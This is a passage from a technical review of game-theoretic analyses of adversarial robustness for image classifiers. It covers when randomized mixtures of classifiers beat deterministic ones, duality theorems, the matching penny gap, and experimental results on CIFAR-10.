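The learner gains on the other two groups, which contain only negative inputs. Those in $U$ were certain errors under $h_1$ and are now errors with probability α. Those across the boundary are still worth moving into $U$, but the attack now succeeds only when the learner draws $h_1$. If $V$ is the zone that contains this last group, the learner's score falls by

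$$(1-\alpha)\,\Big[\Pr(y=-1,\,x\in U)+\Pr(y=-1,\,x\in V)\Big].$$

Pinot and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the norm penalty. There, $h_2$ changes the label in only part of the attackable zone, so the adversary must move any newly exposed positive input by at least some distance δ < ε to fool $h_2$. The theorem requires $\alpha>\max(1-\lambda\delta,\ \lambda(\varepsilon-\delta))$. Since λε is below 1, the first term is always larger, and the condition reduces to α > 1 − λδ. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, this requires the mixture to use $h_2$ less than 2.5% of the time.

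### What remains as the penalty goes to zero?

Because α must exceed 1 − λ, the weight of $h_2$, 1 − α, must be below λ. The improvement is at most this weight, so it is also below λ, and the advantage that the theorem guarantees shrinks to zero as the penalty does.

In the Gaussian example, the improvement is 0.121(1 − α). The table gives its upper limit for three values of λ.

| λ | α must exceed | Worst-case score of $h_1$ | Improvement is below |
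|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.294 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.307 | 0.001 |

The full best response, which swaps the labels on both sides of the boundary, doubles the improvement when λ is small, but the improvement still shrinks in proportion to λ.

At λ = 0, the mixture of thresholds at 0 and 0.5 has a higher adversarial risk than the threshold at 0 alone, by 0.021(1 − α), so giving $h_2$ more weight than the theorem allows does not help. When the learner draws $h_2$, the mixture protects the 15.0% of negative inputs that lie between −0.5 and 0 but exposes the 19.1% of positive inputs that lie between 0.5 and 1. The second group is larger, and without a penalty the adversary has no reason to spare it.

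No other randomized classifier does better in this example. Every classifier, randomized or not, has an error of at least 30.9% against the attack that moves every point by 0.5. The deterministic threshold at 0 achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk when there is no penalty for moving points. With a penalty, no randomized classifier can improve on the threshold's score by more than 0.85λ.

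This weakens the claim about deterministic defenses considerably. Any penalty, however small, rules out an exact equilibrium, because it only has to stop the adversary from making pointless moves. But the benefit of randomizing depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a move is half the value of an error, the mixture in the first row of the table lowers the score by up to a quarter. The theorem guarantees nothing against an adversary who ignores the penalty and respects only the budget, as robustness tests usually assume. Meunier and colleagues make the related point that earlier findings in favour of randomization depend on how one defines the adversary.

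### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training, on their second theorem. It trains a network $h_1$ adversarially, generates adversarial examples against $h_1$, and then trains a second network $h_2$ on those examples in the ordinary way. The final classifier is a mixture of the two networks.

In the theorem, α is the weight of $h_1$, but in the algorithm it is the weight of $h_2$. The researchers chose the algorithm's α by trying a range of values, and they report results for α = 0.2, so the system uses $h_1$ for 80% of inputs. In the theorem's notation this is α = 0.8, which satisfies the condition for the mass penalty only if λ lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

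They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. The main attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the total change within the budget. It ran for 100 steps, compared with 20 during training, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Since the attack had access to both networks and their weights, it could target the mixture as a whole. The table compares the mixture's accuracy with that of a single adversarially trained network.

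| | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Part of the difference on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of the first network. The mixture that reached 0.55 started from a network whose accuracy under attack was 0.46 on its own, not 0.42. A mixture built from the 0.42 network reached 0.52. The second network therefore added 9 or 10 percentage points, not the 13 the table suggests.

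They also used an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10, the mixture and the single network both had an accuracy of 0.60 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4. At a budget of 0.8, the mixture's accuracy was 0.53, while the single network's fell to 0.35.

Pinot and colleagues write that their theorem ensures the mixture does at least as well as the network it starts from. The experiments fall outside that guarantee because the theorem covers two classes and exact best responses, whereas the data have 10 or 100 classes and both the attacks and the trained networks are approximations. Projected gradient descent also includes no penalty for moving an image, and without a penalty the guaranteed improvement is zero. The reported gains therefore depended on the attacks being close to the strongest possible. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk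 and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later evaluations found such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed.

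## When does a mixed equilibrium exist?

If both players can randomize, the order of play does not matter under mild conditions. Meunier and colleagues proved this for an adversary limited only by the perturbation budget. Under their theorem, the adversary always has an optimal strategy, but the learner may have only mixtures that come close to optimal.

### The duality theorem

The learner has a family of classifiers, each identified by a parameter θ in a set Θ. For a neural network, θ is the list of weights. The learner's mixed strategy is a probability distribution μ over Θ. The adversary picks a distribution $Q$ from the set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ of all distributions it can produce by moving inputs at most ε, possibly at random, without changing their labels. The payoff is the expected loss

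$$R(\mu,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

Meunier and colleagues make the following assumptions.

- The loss is measurable and lies between 0 and some fixed number $M$.
- For each θ, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.
- Θ is a Polish space, which means that it has a complete metric and a countable dense subset. Finite sets and the space of all weight vectors of a given length both qualify.
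- The input space is also Polish, and its closed balls are compact, as they are in Euclidean space.

For any data distribution and any finite number of labels, it then follows that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} R(\mu,Q)\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\,\inf_{\mu}\, R(\mu,Q).$$

The 0-1 loss is bounded by 1, and it is upper semicontinuous in the input if the set of misclassified points is closed. This holds for a neural network with continuous activation functions if points on the decision boundary count as errors. An arbitrary measurable classifier can violate this condition, so the theorem does not directly cover a learner with an unrestricted hypothesis class.

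*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses the theorem to derive mixed equilibria for a slightly different formulation of adversarial training.

### Why the order of play stops mattering

The proof uses the convexity and compactness of the adversary's set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$. The set is convex because an adversary who can produce $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ can produce any weighted average of them by choosing between them at random. It is compact in the weak topology, where distributions converge if the averages of all bounded continuous functions converge. This holds because no input moves farther than ε, so probability mass cannot escape to infinity, and because a limit of permitted attacks stays within the budget.

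The payoff is linear in each of μ and $Q$ when the other is held fixed. It is also upper semicontinuous in $Q$, because the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. These are the conditions of a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which requires compactness and semicontinuity for only one of the two players. The learner's set only has to be convex, and the set of all mixtures is convex.

To see why compactness on one side is enough, let $V$ be the infimum of the adversarial risk over all mixtures. We look for a single attack $Q^*$ under which every classifier has risk at least $V$.

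1. For each θ, let $C_\theta$ be the set of attacks that give the classifier θ a risk of at least $V$. Each $C_\theta$ is a closed subset of the compact set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$. If any finitely many of these sets have an attack in common, compactness implies that all of them do.
2. Suppose that $C_{\theta_1},\dots,C_{\theta_n}$ have no attack in common. Each attack gives a list of $n$ risks, one per classifier, and in every list at least one entry is below $V$. The possible lists form a convex set. A separating hyperplane then gives weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, non-negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the risks stays below some $V'<V$ under every attack.
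3. The mixture with these weights has an adversarial risk of at most $V'$. This is impossible, since $V$ is the infimum.

So $Q^*$ exists, and an adversary who moves first can guarantee $V$ but, by weak duality, no more. The argument uses only mixtures of finitely many classifiers, so such mixtures can get arbitrarily close to $V$, even when Θ is infinite.

The same reasoning applies to the penalized game of Pinot and colleagues, which has no pure equilibrium. If the adversary chooses a random plan for moving inputs, its payoff after subtracting the plan's average penalty is still linear in the plan. The payoff is also still upper semicontinuous, because the penalty can only fall when moves shrink to zero in the limit. By Fan's theorem, the game therefore has no duality gap when both players can randomize.

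### The learner may have no best mixture

An upper semicontinuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum, so the adversary has an optimal attack. The assumptions don't guarantee that the learner has an optimal strategy, so in general Meunier and colleagues obtain only a δ-approximate equilibrium for every δ > 0.

The learner may have no optimal strategy, as in the following example. Suppose every input is at 0 with a positive label, and ε = 1. The learner can choose from infinitely many classifiers $h_1,h_2,\dots$, where $h_n$ labels every point positive except those in a tiny closed interval around $1/n$. The intervals do not overlap, so each perturbation fools at most one classifier.

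If the learner mixes the first $N$ classifiers equally, its adversarial risk is $1/N$, which it can bring as close to 0 as it likes by increasing $N$. But any distribution over the list gives some $h_n$ a positive probability, and the adversary can move the input into that classifier's interval. The value of the game is therefore 0, but no mixture achieves it, so the game has only approximate equilibria.

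### Conditions for an exact equilibrium

The theorem gives an exact equilibrium if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. Lower semicontinuity means that when a sequence of parameters converges, the loss at the limit is no larger than the limit of the losses. In the example, we could make Θ compact by adding the limit of the list, a classifier that outputs "positive" everywhere. This classifier would have risk 0.

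Compactness of Θ alone is not enough. A classifier's label depends only on the sign of its score, so we can shrink the scores of $h_n$ towards zero as $n$ grows without changing any label. The limit has a score of 0 everywhere, so every input lies on its decision boundary and counts as an error. Adding this limit makes Θ compact but does not help the learner.

Lower semicontinuity is a severe restriction on the 0-1 loss. If the score varies continuously with θ, the parameters that misclassify any labelled input form a closed set. Lower semicontinuity requires this set to be open too. In a connected parameter space, such as a ball of weight vectors, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The loss can therefore be lower semicontinuous only if, for each labelled input, either every classifier in the family is right or every one is wrong.

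If boundary points counted as correct, the loss would be lower semicontinuous in θ but no longer upper semicontinuous in the input. For compact Θ, Fan's theorem would then apply with the players' roles exchanged, so the learner would have an optimal mixture, but the adversary might have no optimal attack.

Exact equilibria also exist in several more special cases.

**Finitely many classifiers.** A mixture of $L$ classifiers is a list of $L$ weights. Meunier and colleagues point out that the adversarial risk is a continuous function of these weights, so some choice of weights minimizes it. The adversary may still have infinitely many strategies.

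*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) assumes compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff. Glicksberg's extension of Nash's theorem then gives an exact mixed equilibrium, but the 0-1 loss is not continuous.

**Convex losses.** If Θ is a convex set and the loss is convex in θ, the average of several parameters does at least as well as a mixture of them, so the learner does not need to randomize. Meunier and colleagues show that the duality gap is then zero even for deterministic classifiers. They add that the learner reaches its optimum if Θ is compact, but this also requires the loss to be lower semicontinuous in θ. For example, a loss equal to θ for 0 < θ ≤ 1 and to 1 at θ = 0 is convex on the compact set [0, 1] but has no minimum.

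*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in a game with linear classifiers and the convex hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$. Meunier and colleagues consider the convex case of limited use, because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack.

If two classes lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearer class makes no errors under any attack. If the learner is allowed to use it, this classifier forms a pure equilibrium with any adversary strategy.

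### Who has to randomize?

In the example on the line from Meunier and colleagues, negative inputs are at 0 and positive inputs are at −1 and 1. This game has an exact equilibrium in which the learner mixes $f_1$ and $f_2$ evenly and the adversary splits the negative inputs evenly between −1 and 1.

Suppose that the learner uses $f_1$ with probability $q$ and the adversary sends a share $r$ of the negative inputs to −1 and the rest to 1. All positive inputs go to 0. The risk is then

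$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[qr+(1-q)(1-r)\big].$$

This equals 3/4 if either player mixes evenly, whatever the other does. For any other $q$ the adversary can force more than 3/4, and for any other $r$ the learner can get below 3/4. The adversary has some choice over the exact destinations. For example, it can send the positive inputs at −1 to any point between −1/2 and 0.

The next table gives the risk in the same example when only some of the players may randomize.

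| Who may randomize | Adversary moves first | Learner moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the learner | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Only the adversary | 3/4 | 1 |
| Both | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Only the player who moves first benefits from randomizing. If the adversary has already committed to an attack, the risk of a mixture is an average of the risks of its classifiers, and the best single classifier does at least as well. Meunier and colleagues prove this in general, so when the adversary moves first, the risk is the same for deterministic and randomized learners.

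Combined with the duality theorem, this implies that if the adversary may randomize, the randomization gap equals the duality gap of the game with a deterministic learner. The randomization gap is the lowest adversarial risk among deterministic classifiers minus the lowest among randomized ones. In the example, both gaps are 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

The theorem does not establish whether this gap is positive. Meunier and colleagues write that their result suggests randomized classifiers could be substantially more robust, but a game with no duality gap can also have a deterministic optimal classifier. They acknowledge that it was still unknown exactly when the learner needs to randomize.

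### The gain depends on the permitted classifiers

The gain in the three-point example disappears once the learner may answer "negative" everywhere, which has an adversarial risk of only 1/2.

A learner with access to all linear classifiers already has this option. The two classifiers answer "positive" where their scores, $f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12$ and $f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12$, are above zero. The average of the two scores is

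$$\tfrac12\big(f_1(x)+f_2(x)\big)=-\tfrac12,$$

which is negative for every $x$. So averaging the two functions gives a risk of 1/2, while drawing one of them at random gives 3/4. Moving the boundary of $f_1$ from −0.5 to −1.1 works too. Negative inputs can then no longer reach the region labelled positive, and the only errors are on positive inputs. This raises the error without an attack from 1/4 to 1/2 but halves the adversarial risk.

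Adding classifiers to the family can never raise the value of the game, so an advantage of mixing within a small family may vanish in a larger one. Meunier and colleagues tested a small family in a simulation that replaced the three points with Gaussian distributions in the plane, with negative inputs centred at the origin and positive inputs at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). They generated ten random linear classifiers, each with an error below 0.4 on the unperturbed training data, and computed a near-optimal mixture with one of the paper's algorithms. The mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best of the ten when the budget was above 2. But the 0.4 limit excluded constant classifiers, whose error on these balanced classes is about 0.5 at every budget. The simulation supports mixing within the chosen ten, but it did not test whether a different linear classifier would have done better.

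### Earlier games with restricted strategies

Before this theorem, researchers had proved that equilibria exist in games that limit one or both players to simpler strategies. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) studies attacks on spam and malware filters. In its game, the learner draws the weights of a linear classifier from a Gaussian distribution, and the attacker draws each modified input from another Gaussian. Each player chooses only the means and standard deviations of their distribution, from a bounded set.

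The learner and the attacker minimize separate objectives that do not sum to zero. The learner's objective is the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker's is a hinge loss for the opposite labels plus the squared distance it moves the inputs, a penalty that replaces a fixed limit on perturbation size. The expected objectives are continuous, and each is convex in its own player's parameters, so a theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees an exact equilibrium.

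The convexity that guarantees this equilibrium also removes the reason to randomize. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex cost over a Gaussian is never below the cost at the Gaussian's mean. For any mean, each player therefore does best with the smallest standard deviation allowed. If that can be zero, neither player needs to randomize. The 0-1 loss is not convex, which is why mixing can reduce the risk in the three-point example when only $f_1$ and $f_2$ are available.

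Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, kept the 0-1 loss and the perturbation budget but gave the learner a finite set of classifiers. The adversary can choose from a continuum of perturbations, but with $n$ classifiers and $k$ labels there are at most $k^n$ patterns of predicted labels, and perturbations that produce the same pattern have the same payoff. The game is therefore effectively finite, so it has an exact mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

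They play this game separately on each data point, which they describe as no loss of generality because the adversary can perturb each point independently. But this lets the learner use a different mixture for each input. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the adversary can fool only classifier A on the first and only classifier B on the second. A learner who plays the games separately uses B on the first input and A on the second, and makes no errors. A learner who must use one mixture for both inputs has a risk of 1/2, whatever the weights. The game of Meunier and colleagues requires a single mixture, so its value can be higher than the average of the separate values.

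Perdomo and Singer also measured how much the adversary gains from randomizing. They attacked five linear classifiers on 100 images of handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s that all five had classified correctly. They scored each attack by the accuracy of the best classifier for each image, averaged over the images. The best single perturbation against an equal mixture of the classifiers left this accuracy at 30%, and a randomized attack lowered it to 16.8%. For five neural networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the figures were 36% and 24.2%. The neural-network attacks were only approximately optimal, so the second comparison is less exact.

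*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) later restricted both players to a finite list of known attacks and defenses. This reduces the game to a payoff table with an exact equilibrium, but that equilibrium guarantees nothing against attacks outside the list.

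## When does randomizing within a limited family of classifiers pay?

Meunier and colleagues left open when a learner who moves first needs to randomize. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for any family of classifiers. It shows that a mixture's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus a quantity called the expected matching penny gap.

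### The matching penny gap

A classifier is vulnerable at a labelled input $(x,y)$ if the adversary can make it err there by moving $x$ at most ε. For a mixture μ, let $v$ be the total weight of the vulnerable classifiers and $s$ the largest weight that a single perturbation can fool:

$$v(x,y)=\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\neq y\text{ for some }x'\text{ with }d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\big),$$

$$s(x,y)=\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\neq y\big).$$

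The matching penny gap is $\pi(x,y)=v(x,y)-s(x,y)$. It is never negative, because every classifier that a perturbation fools is vulnerable. It is zero if one perturbation fools all the vulnerable classifiers.

The name comes from the coin game. Suppose the learner draws one of two classifiers with equal probability, and the adversary can fool either one but needs a different perturbation for each. The adversary then has to guess which classifier the learner will draw, just as Even has to guess Odd's coin. Here $v=1$ and $s=1/2$, so the gap is 1/2.

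Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes,

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The identity follows from computing the two risks separately and subtracting one from the other. The adversarial risk of a mixture is the expected value of the supremum that defines $s$, so $R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)]$. The adversarial risk of a single classifier $h$ is the probability that $h$ is vulnerable at a random input. Averaging this over μ and exchanging the order of the two averages gives $\mathbb{E}[v(x,y)]$.

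In the three-point example on the line, $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have adversarial risk 1. The negative inputs have probability 1/2 and a gap of 1/2 under the even mixture. The positive inputs have no gap, since moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. The mixture's risk is therefore 1 − (1/2)(1/2) = 3/4, as before.

### When a mixture beats the whole family

It follows from the identity that a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. To beat every classifier in a family $\mathcal{H}$, it must satisfy

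$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(h)\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_\varepsilon(h).$$

The right-hand side is how much higher the members' risk is, on average, than that of the best classifier in the family. If two classifiers share the lowest risk, the right-hand side is zero for a mixture of them, and any positive expected gap is enough. If the second classifier's risk is higher by δ, an even mixture of the two needs an expected gap above δ/2.

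Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with the largest possible gain. All inputs are at the centre of a circle of radius ε, and each classifier's boundary is a line that touches the circle at one point. The adversary can fool any one of these classifiers by moving the input to that point, so each has an adversarial risk of 1. But no perturbation fools two of them, so if the learner draws the line's direction uniformly at random, any given perturbation has probability zero of succeeding and the mixture's risk is 0. This gain is possible only because the family excludes lines slightly farther from the centre, any one of which would have risk 0 alone.

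Classifiers with nested positive regions, such as thresholds on a line that all label larger numbers positive, are at the other extreme. If the adversary can push a negative input into several of the regions, pushing it into the smallest of these fools all of those classifiers at once. Similarly, pushing a positive input out of the largest region it can be pushed out of also takes it out of every smaller one. The gap is therefore always zero, and a mixture's risk is exactly the average of its members' risks. This is why mixing thresholds at 0 and 0.5 raised the risk in the Gaussian example without a penalty.

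### An example with linear classifiers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct a case in which a mixture beats every linear classifier, not just those on a hand-picked list. The data consist of four points in the plane, and ε = 1 in straight-line distance. The positive point, at (0, 1), has probability 1/2. The three negative points, at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2), each have probability 1/6.

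A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ and labels a point positive if the score is above zero. If $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$, the absolute value of the score is the point's distance to the boundary. The classifier is then safe at the positive point if the score there is above 1, and at a negative point if the score there is below −1.

No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3. A lower risk would require the classifier to be safe at the positive point, which alone accounts for half the probability, and at two or more of the negative points.

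- **Left and right.** The score at their midpoint, (0, 1.1), would be below −1, while the score at (0, 1) would be above 1. These points are only 0.1 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.1.
- **Left and bottom.** Safety at the positive, bottom and left points requires $w_2+b>1$, $2w_2-b>1$ and $2.7w_1-1.1w_2-b>1$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_2>2/3$. Adding the first and third gives $2.7w_1-0.1w_2>2$, so $w_1>62/81\approx0.765$. Then $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is above 1.03, although it must equal 1.
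- **Right and bottom.** This case is the mirror image of the previous one.

Classifiers that give every point the same label have a risk of 1/2, so 1/3 is the lowest possible value. Two mirror-image classifiers reach it:

$$f_1:\;0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537>0,\qquad f_2:\;-0.825x_1+0.565x_2+0.537>0.$$

The table shows what happens at each point under attack.

| Point | Probability | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Error of the even mixture | Gap |
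|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1/2 | safe | safe | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1/6 | safe | error | 1/2 | 0 |
| Right | 1/6 | error | safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1/6 | error | error | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The even mixture has a risk of 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is 1/12 below that of the best linear classifier. The whole difference comes from the bottom point. Each boundary passes within 0.6 of it, so the adversary can fool either classifier there. It can't fool both at once, because the wedge where both output "positive" has its tip at (0, −0.95), which is 1.05 away. The mixture therefore errs at this point with probability 1/2 instead of 1, and since the point has probability 1/6, this lowers the risk by 1/12.

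If the learner draws $f_1$ with probability $q$, the risk is $\tfrac13-\tfrac16\min(q,1-q)$, which is below 1/3 whenever $0<q<1$. But a slight increase in ε, to 1.06, lets the adversary reach the wedge, and mixing these two classifiers then no longer lowers the risk.

### Families for which mixing cannot help

With two classes, a classifier is determined by its positive region. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that if the union and intersection of any two positive regions in a family are also positive regions in that family, then no mixture of finitely many of its classifiers has a lower adversarial risk than the infimum over the family.

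An even mixture of two classifiers with regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ shows why. Consider a negative input. If the adversary can move it into $A_1\cap A_2$, the mixture always errs. If the adversary can only reach $A_1\cup A_2$, the mixture errs half the time. Now consider two deterministic classifiers, $h_\cap$ with positive region $A_1\cap A_2$ and $h_\cup$ with positive region $A_1\cup A_2$. Both err in the former case and only $h_\cup$ errs in the latter, so their average error equals the mixture's. For positive inputs the same argument works with $h_\cap$ and $h_\cup$ exchanged. Therefore

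$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\tfrac12R_\varepsilon(h_\cap)+\tfrac12R_\varepsilon(h_\cup),$$

and at least one of the two deterministic classifiers does as well as the mixture. If both belong to the family, mixing gains nothing. Larger and uneven mixtures split in a similar way, into regions built from the members' regions by unions and intersections.

The family of all measurable classifiers is closed in this sense. So is any nested family, because the union of two nested regions is the larger one and their intersection is the smaller one. The family of monotone classifiers, for which raising any feature never changes the answer from "positive" to "negative", is also closed. In a closed family, two optimal classifiers can have a matching penny gap only on a set of inputs with probability zero, since otherwise mixing them would beat the optimum.

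Linear classifiers do not form a closed family, because their positive regions are half-planes and two half-planes with different directions usually intersect in a wedge. In the four-point example, a classifier that is positive only on the wedge where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both positive has an adversarial risk of 0. The classifier that is positive on the union of their positive regions has a risk of 1/2. The average of these two risks is 1/4, which is the risk of the mixture. A learner restricted to linear classifiers benefits from mixing because it cannot use the wedge.

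Closure is sufficient but not necessary for mixing to offer no gain. For example, if some linear classifier already has zero adversarial risk on the data, mixing cannot improve on it.

### How much can M classifiers gain?

Dbouk and Shanbhag studied mixtures of a fixed number of classifiers. Suppose there are two, with adversarial risks $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let $P$ be the probability of an input at which both are vulnerable but no perturbation fools both. If the learner draws the first classifier with probability α, the gap at such an input is the smaller of the two weights, so the mixture's risk is

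$$\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2-\min(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,P.$$

As a function of α, this consists of two straight lines that meet at α = 1/2, so its minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The even mixture has a risk of $\tfrac12(r_1+r_2-P)$, and it beats both members exactly when

$$P>|r_1-r_2|.$$

In that case, the learner should draw the two classifiers with equal probability, even if one is more robust than the other. In all other cases, it can do no better than use the more robust classifier alone.

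Since $P$ cannot exceed the smaller of the two risks, no mixture of two classifiers has a risk below

$$\min\Big\{\tfrac12\max(r_1,r_2),\;\min(r_1,r_2)\Big\}.$$

A second classifier is therefore useless if its risk is at least twice that of the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag apply this result to Boosted Adversarial Training, whose second network has an adversarial risk of 1. The first network's accuracy under attack is 0.46, so the mixture's can be at most 0.50. The reported 0.55 must have come from attacks that were too weak.

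With three classifiers, the best weights need not be equal. Suppose that on half of the inputs, one perturbation fools both classifiers 2 and 3, and another fools only classifier 1. On the other half, classifier 1 is safe and the adversary can fool either 2 or 3 but not both. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give a risk of ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8, while equal weights give 1/2, no better than classifier 1 alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for any three classifiers, the learner can find the best weights by comparing only ten sets: the three single classifiers, the three pairs with equal weights, the three arrangements of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and equal weights on all three.

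For $M$ classifiers with risks $0<r_1\le\dots\le r_M$, they prove that every mixture satisfies

$$\min_{1\le k\le M}\frac{r_k}{k}\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\le\;r_M.$$

The upper bound holds because a mixture is never worse than the average of its members. Deterministic ensembles that average the members' scores have no such guarantee.

For the lower bound, note that the adversary can always fool at least the vulnerable classifier with the largest weight. For each number $t$ between 0 and 1, let $k_t$ be the number of classifiers with weight above $t$. Any $k$ of the classifiers include one with a risk of $r_k$ or more. So whenever $k_t$ is at least 1, the probability that some classifier with weight above $t$ is vulnerable is at least $r_{k_t}$. Integrating over these values of $t$ gives

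$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)\;\ge\;\int r_{k_t}\,dt\;=\;\int\frac{r_{k_t}}{k_t}\,k_t\,dt\;\ge\;\min_k\frac{r_k}{k}\int k_t\,dt,$$

and the last integral equals the sum of the weights, which is 1.

If all members have the same risk $r$, mixing can reduce it to $r/M$ at best. The tangent lines around the circle achieve this, since an even mixture of $M$ of them has a risk of $1/M$. Adding much weaker members does not lower the bound. With risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the three ratios are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, so the bound is 0.25, the same as for the first two classifiers alone. Neither bound can be improved if only the members' risks are known, but for a particular set of classifiers, even the best mixture may have a risk far above the lower bound. In the four-point example, the lower bound is 1/6, while the even mixture has a risk of 1/4.

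### Gains with trained networks

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a training method for randomized ensembles. It trains the first network adversarially. Each later network starts from the previous network's weights and trains on attacks against the whole current mixture, including itself. This is meant to keep the members' risks low and similar while making them vulnerable to different perturbations.

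The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The middle column is for a simpler mixture of adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

| Network and size of mixture | Single network | Independent training | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
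| ResNet-18, four members | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

Mixing raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, and independent training alone produced most of that gain. The gains are small compared with what the theory allows, since four networks as robust as the single ResNet-18 could in principle reach 87%. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute the shortfall to transferability: a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool the others, which keeps the matching penny gap small.

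A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, trained with an earlier method called MRBoost, reached 52.15%, almost the same as the BARRE mixture. The ensemble runs all four networks on every image, while the mixture runs only one, so in this comparison randomizing saved three quarters of the computation but did not add robustness.

All these figures depend on the quality of the attack. Computing $s$ exactly requires finding the heaviest set of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool, which is a hard combinatorial problem. An attack that misses this set underestimates $s$ and so overstates the benefit of mixing.

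### A hidden draw and a single attempt

In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' analysis, the adversary can query the system without limit but cannot see or influence which classifier is drawn. If it could see the draw, the gap would disappear from the risk identity. An adversary who sees the draw in a fraction ρ of cases reduces the expected gap by that fraction.

To keep its choice of classifier hidden, a system must draw again for every query. If it drew once and kept either $f_1$ or $f_2$, an attacker could submit the right-hand point, which $f_1$ labels positive and $f_2$ labels negative, and learn from the answer which classifier to attack.

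New draws create a different problem, because an attack that fails can succeed on the next attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who needs only one misclassification and resubmits the same input until it gets one. If the system answers correctly with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, it survives $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. Against a mixture, the attacker does best to repeat the perturbation that fools the largest weight of classifiers, so the probability of at least one error is

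$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[1-(1-s(x,y))^N\big].$$

In the four-point example, $s$ is 1/2 at each negative point and 0 at the positive one. The best linear classifier always assigns the same label to the same input, so repeating an input does not help an attacker against it.

| Attempts | Error at a negative point | Risk of the even mixture | Risk of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
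| 2 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.484 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The mixture loses its advantage when the attacker gets a second attempt. As the number of attempts grows, the risk of any finite mixture approaches the probability that at least one of its members is vulnerable. That probability is at least as high as the risk of the worst member, so an attacker with many attempts can do more damage than one who sees which classifier was drawn but has only one attempt.

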